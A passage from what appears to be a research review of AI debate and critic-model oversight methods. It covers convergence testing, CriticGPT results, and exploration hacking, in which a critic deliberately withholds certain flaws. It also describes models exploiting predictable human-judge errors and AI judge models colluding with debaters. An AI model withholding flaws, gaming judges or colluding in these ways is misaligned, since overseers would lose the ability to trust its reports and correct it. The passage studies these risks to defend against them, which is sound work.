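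| No winning obfuscated arguments | The critic can't locate the faulty step | Yes |
| Stability: small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion | The newer protocols approximate a full check | If it relies on estimated probabilities or random checks |
| Human judgments have no large systematic errors | Debaters learn to exploit them | Yes, wherever human judgment sets the reward or the final verdict |
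| Training continues during use, and single mistakes do little damage | The agent may behave differently on new tasks | Yes, if people rely on what training taught. Checking every new answer reduces this need |

Convergence is hard to prove because training can settle on a strategy that isn't the best. The DeepMind experimenters tested Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. After about 40% of training, neither showed consistent improvement. This suggests learning had levelled off, but not that Bob had found the strongest possible criticism.

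A model might also avoid a successful strategy on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a critic could never mention a certain kind of security bug. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. A developer could similarly freeze a set of answers and train a new critic on them. If the new critic finds many more serious flaws than the old one did, the old one was missing or withholding them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, since the new critic might hold back in the same way.

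Human error matters most when it is predictable. Suppose a judge gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong. A right answer still earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training favours the right answer. Now suppose the judge is nearly always correct but accepts any false claim that cites an official-sounding standard. Her error rate may be tiny before training, but a model that discovers this weakness can exploit it in every answer. Adding a C3 doesn't help if its writer can exploit it too.

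Training also needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the sketch uses a model that imitates human judges. That model must also be accurate, but it could misrepresent people's judgments or collude with the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

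### Training without an answer key

Nearly all the gains above come from tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, proofs, planted bugs and multiple-choice questions. In several experiments the reward didn't use the known answers, which is promising, but the experimenters still needed those answers to tell whether training had worked. Kong and colleagues used expert notes in the reward itself, so their method doesn't work directly on questions where experts have no agreed answer.

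The main exception is a test of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of the data wasn't code, and only human ratings defined success. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

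The difference suggests that critics can help outside code, but the comparison is biased towards CriticGPT. The 24% covers only answers it chose to criticise, and it was trained to write critiques that contractors rate highly. A persuasive false objection would raise the figure as much as a correct one. Contractors found no substantial problem in the other 76% of cases, so most of its objections were minor, mistaken or unconvincing.

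Debate has an advantage on tasks such as giving policy advice, because its reward needs only a judge, not an answer key. But it relies heavily on that judge. The DeepMind paper warns that on subjective tasks an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one. In maths, the judge can at least recalculate a disputed step.

A developer could test whether training makes a critic more honest by planting errors, agreed on by experts, in half of a set of policy reports. Reviewers who don't know which reports were altered would assess the objections the critic makes to all of them before and after training. If the critic has become more honest, reviewers should accept more of its objections to the altered reports and no more of its objections to the others. If acceptance rises equally for both, the critic has probably just become more persuasive.
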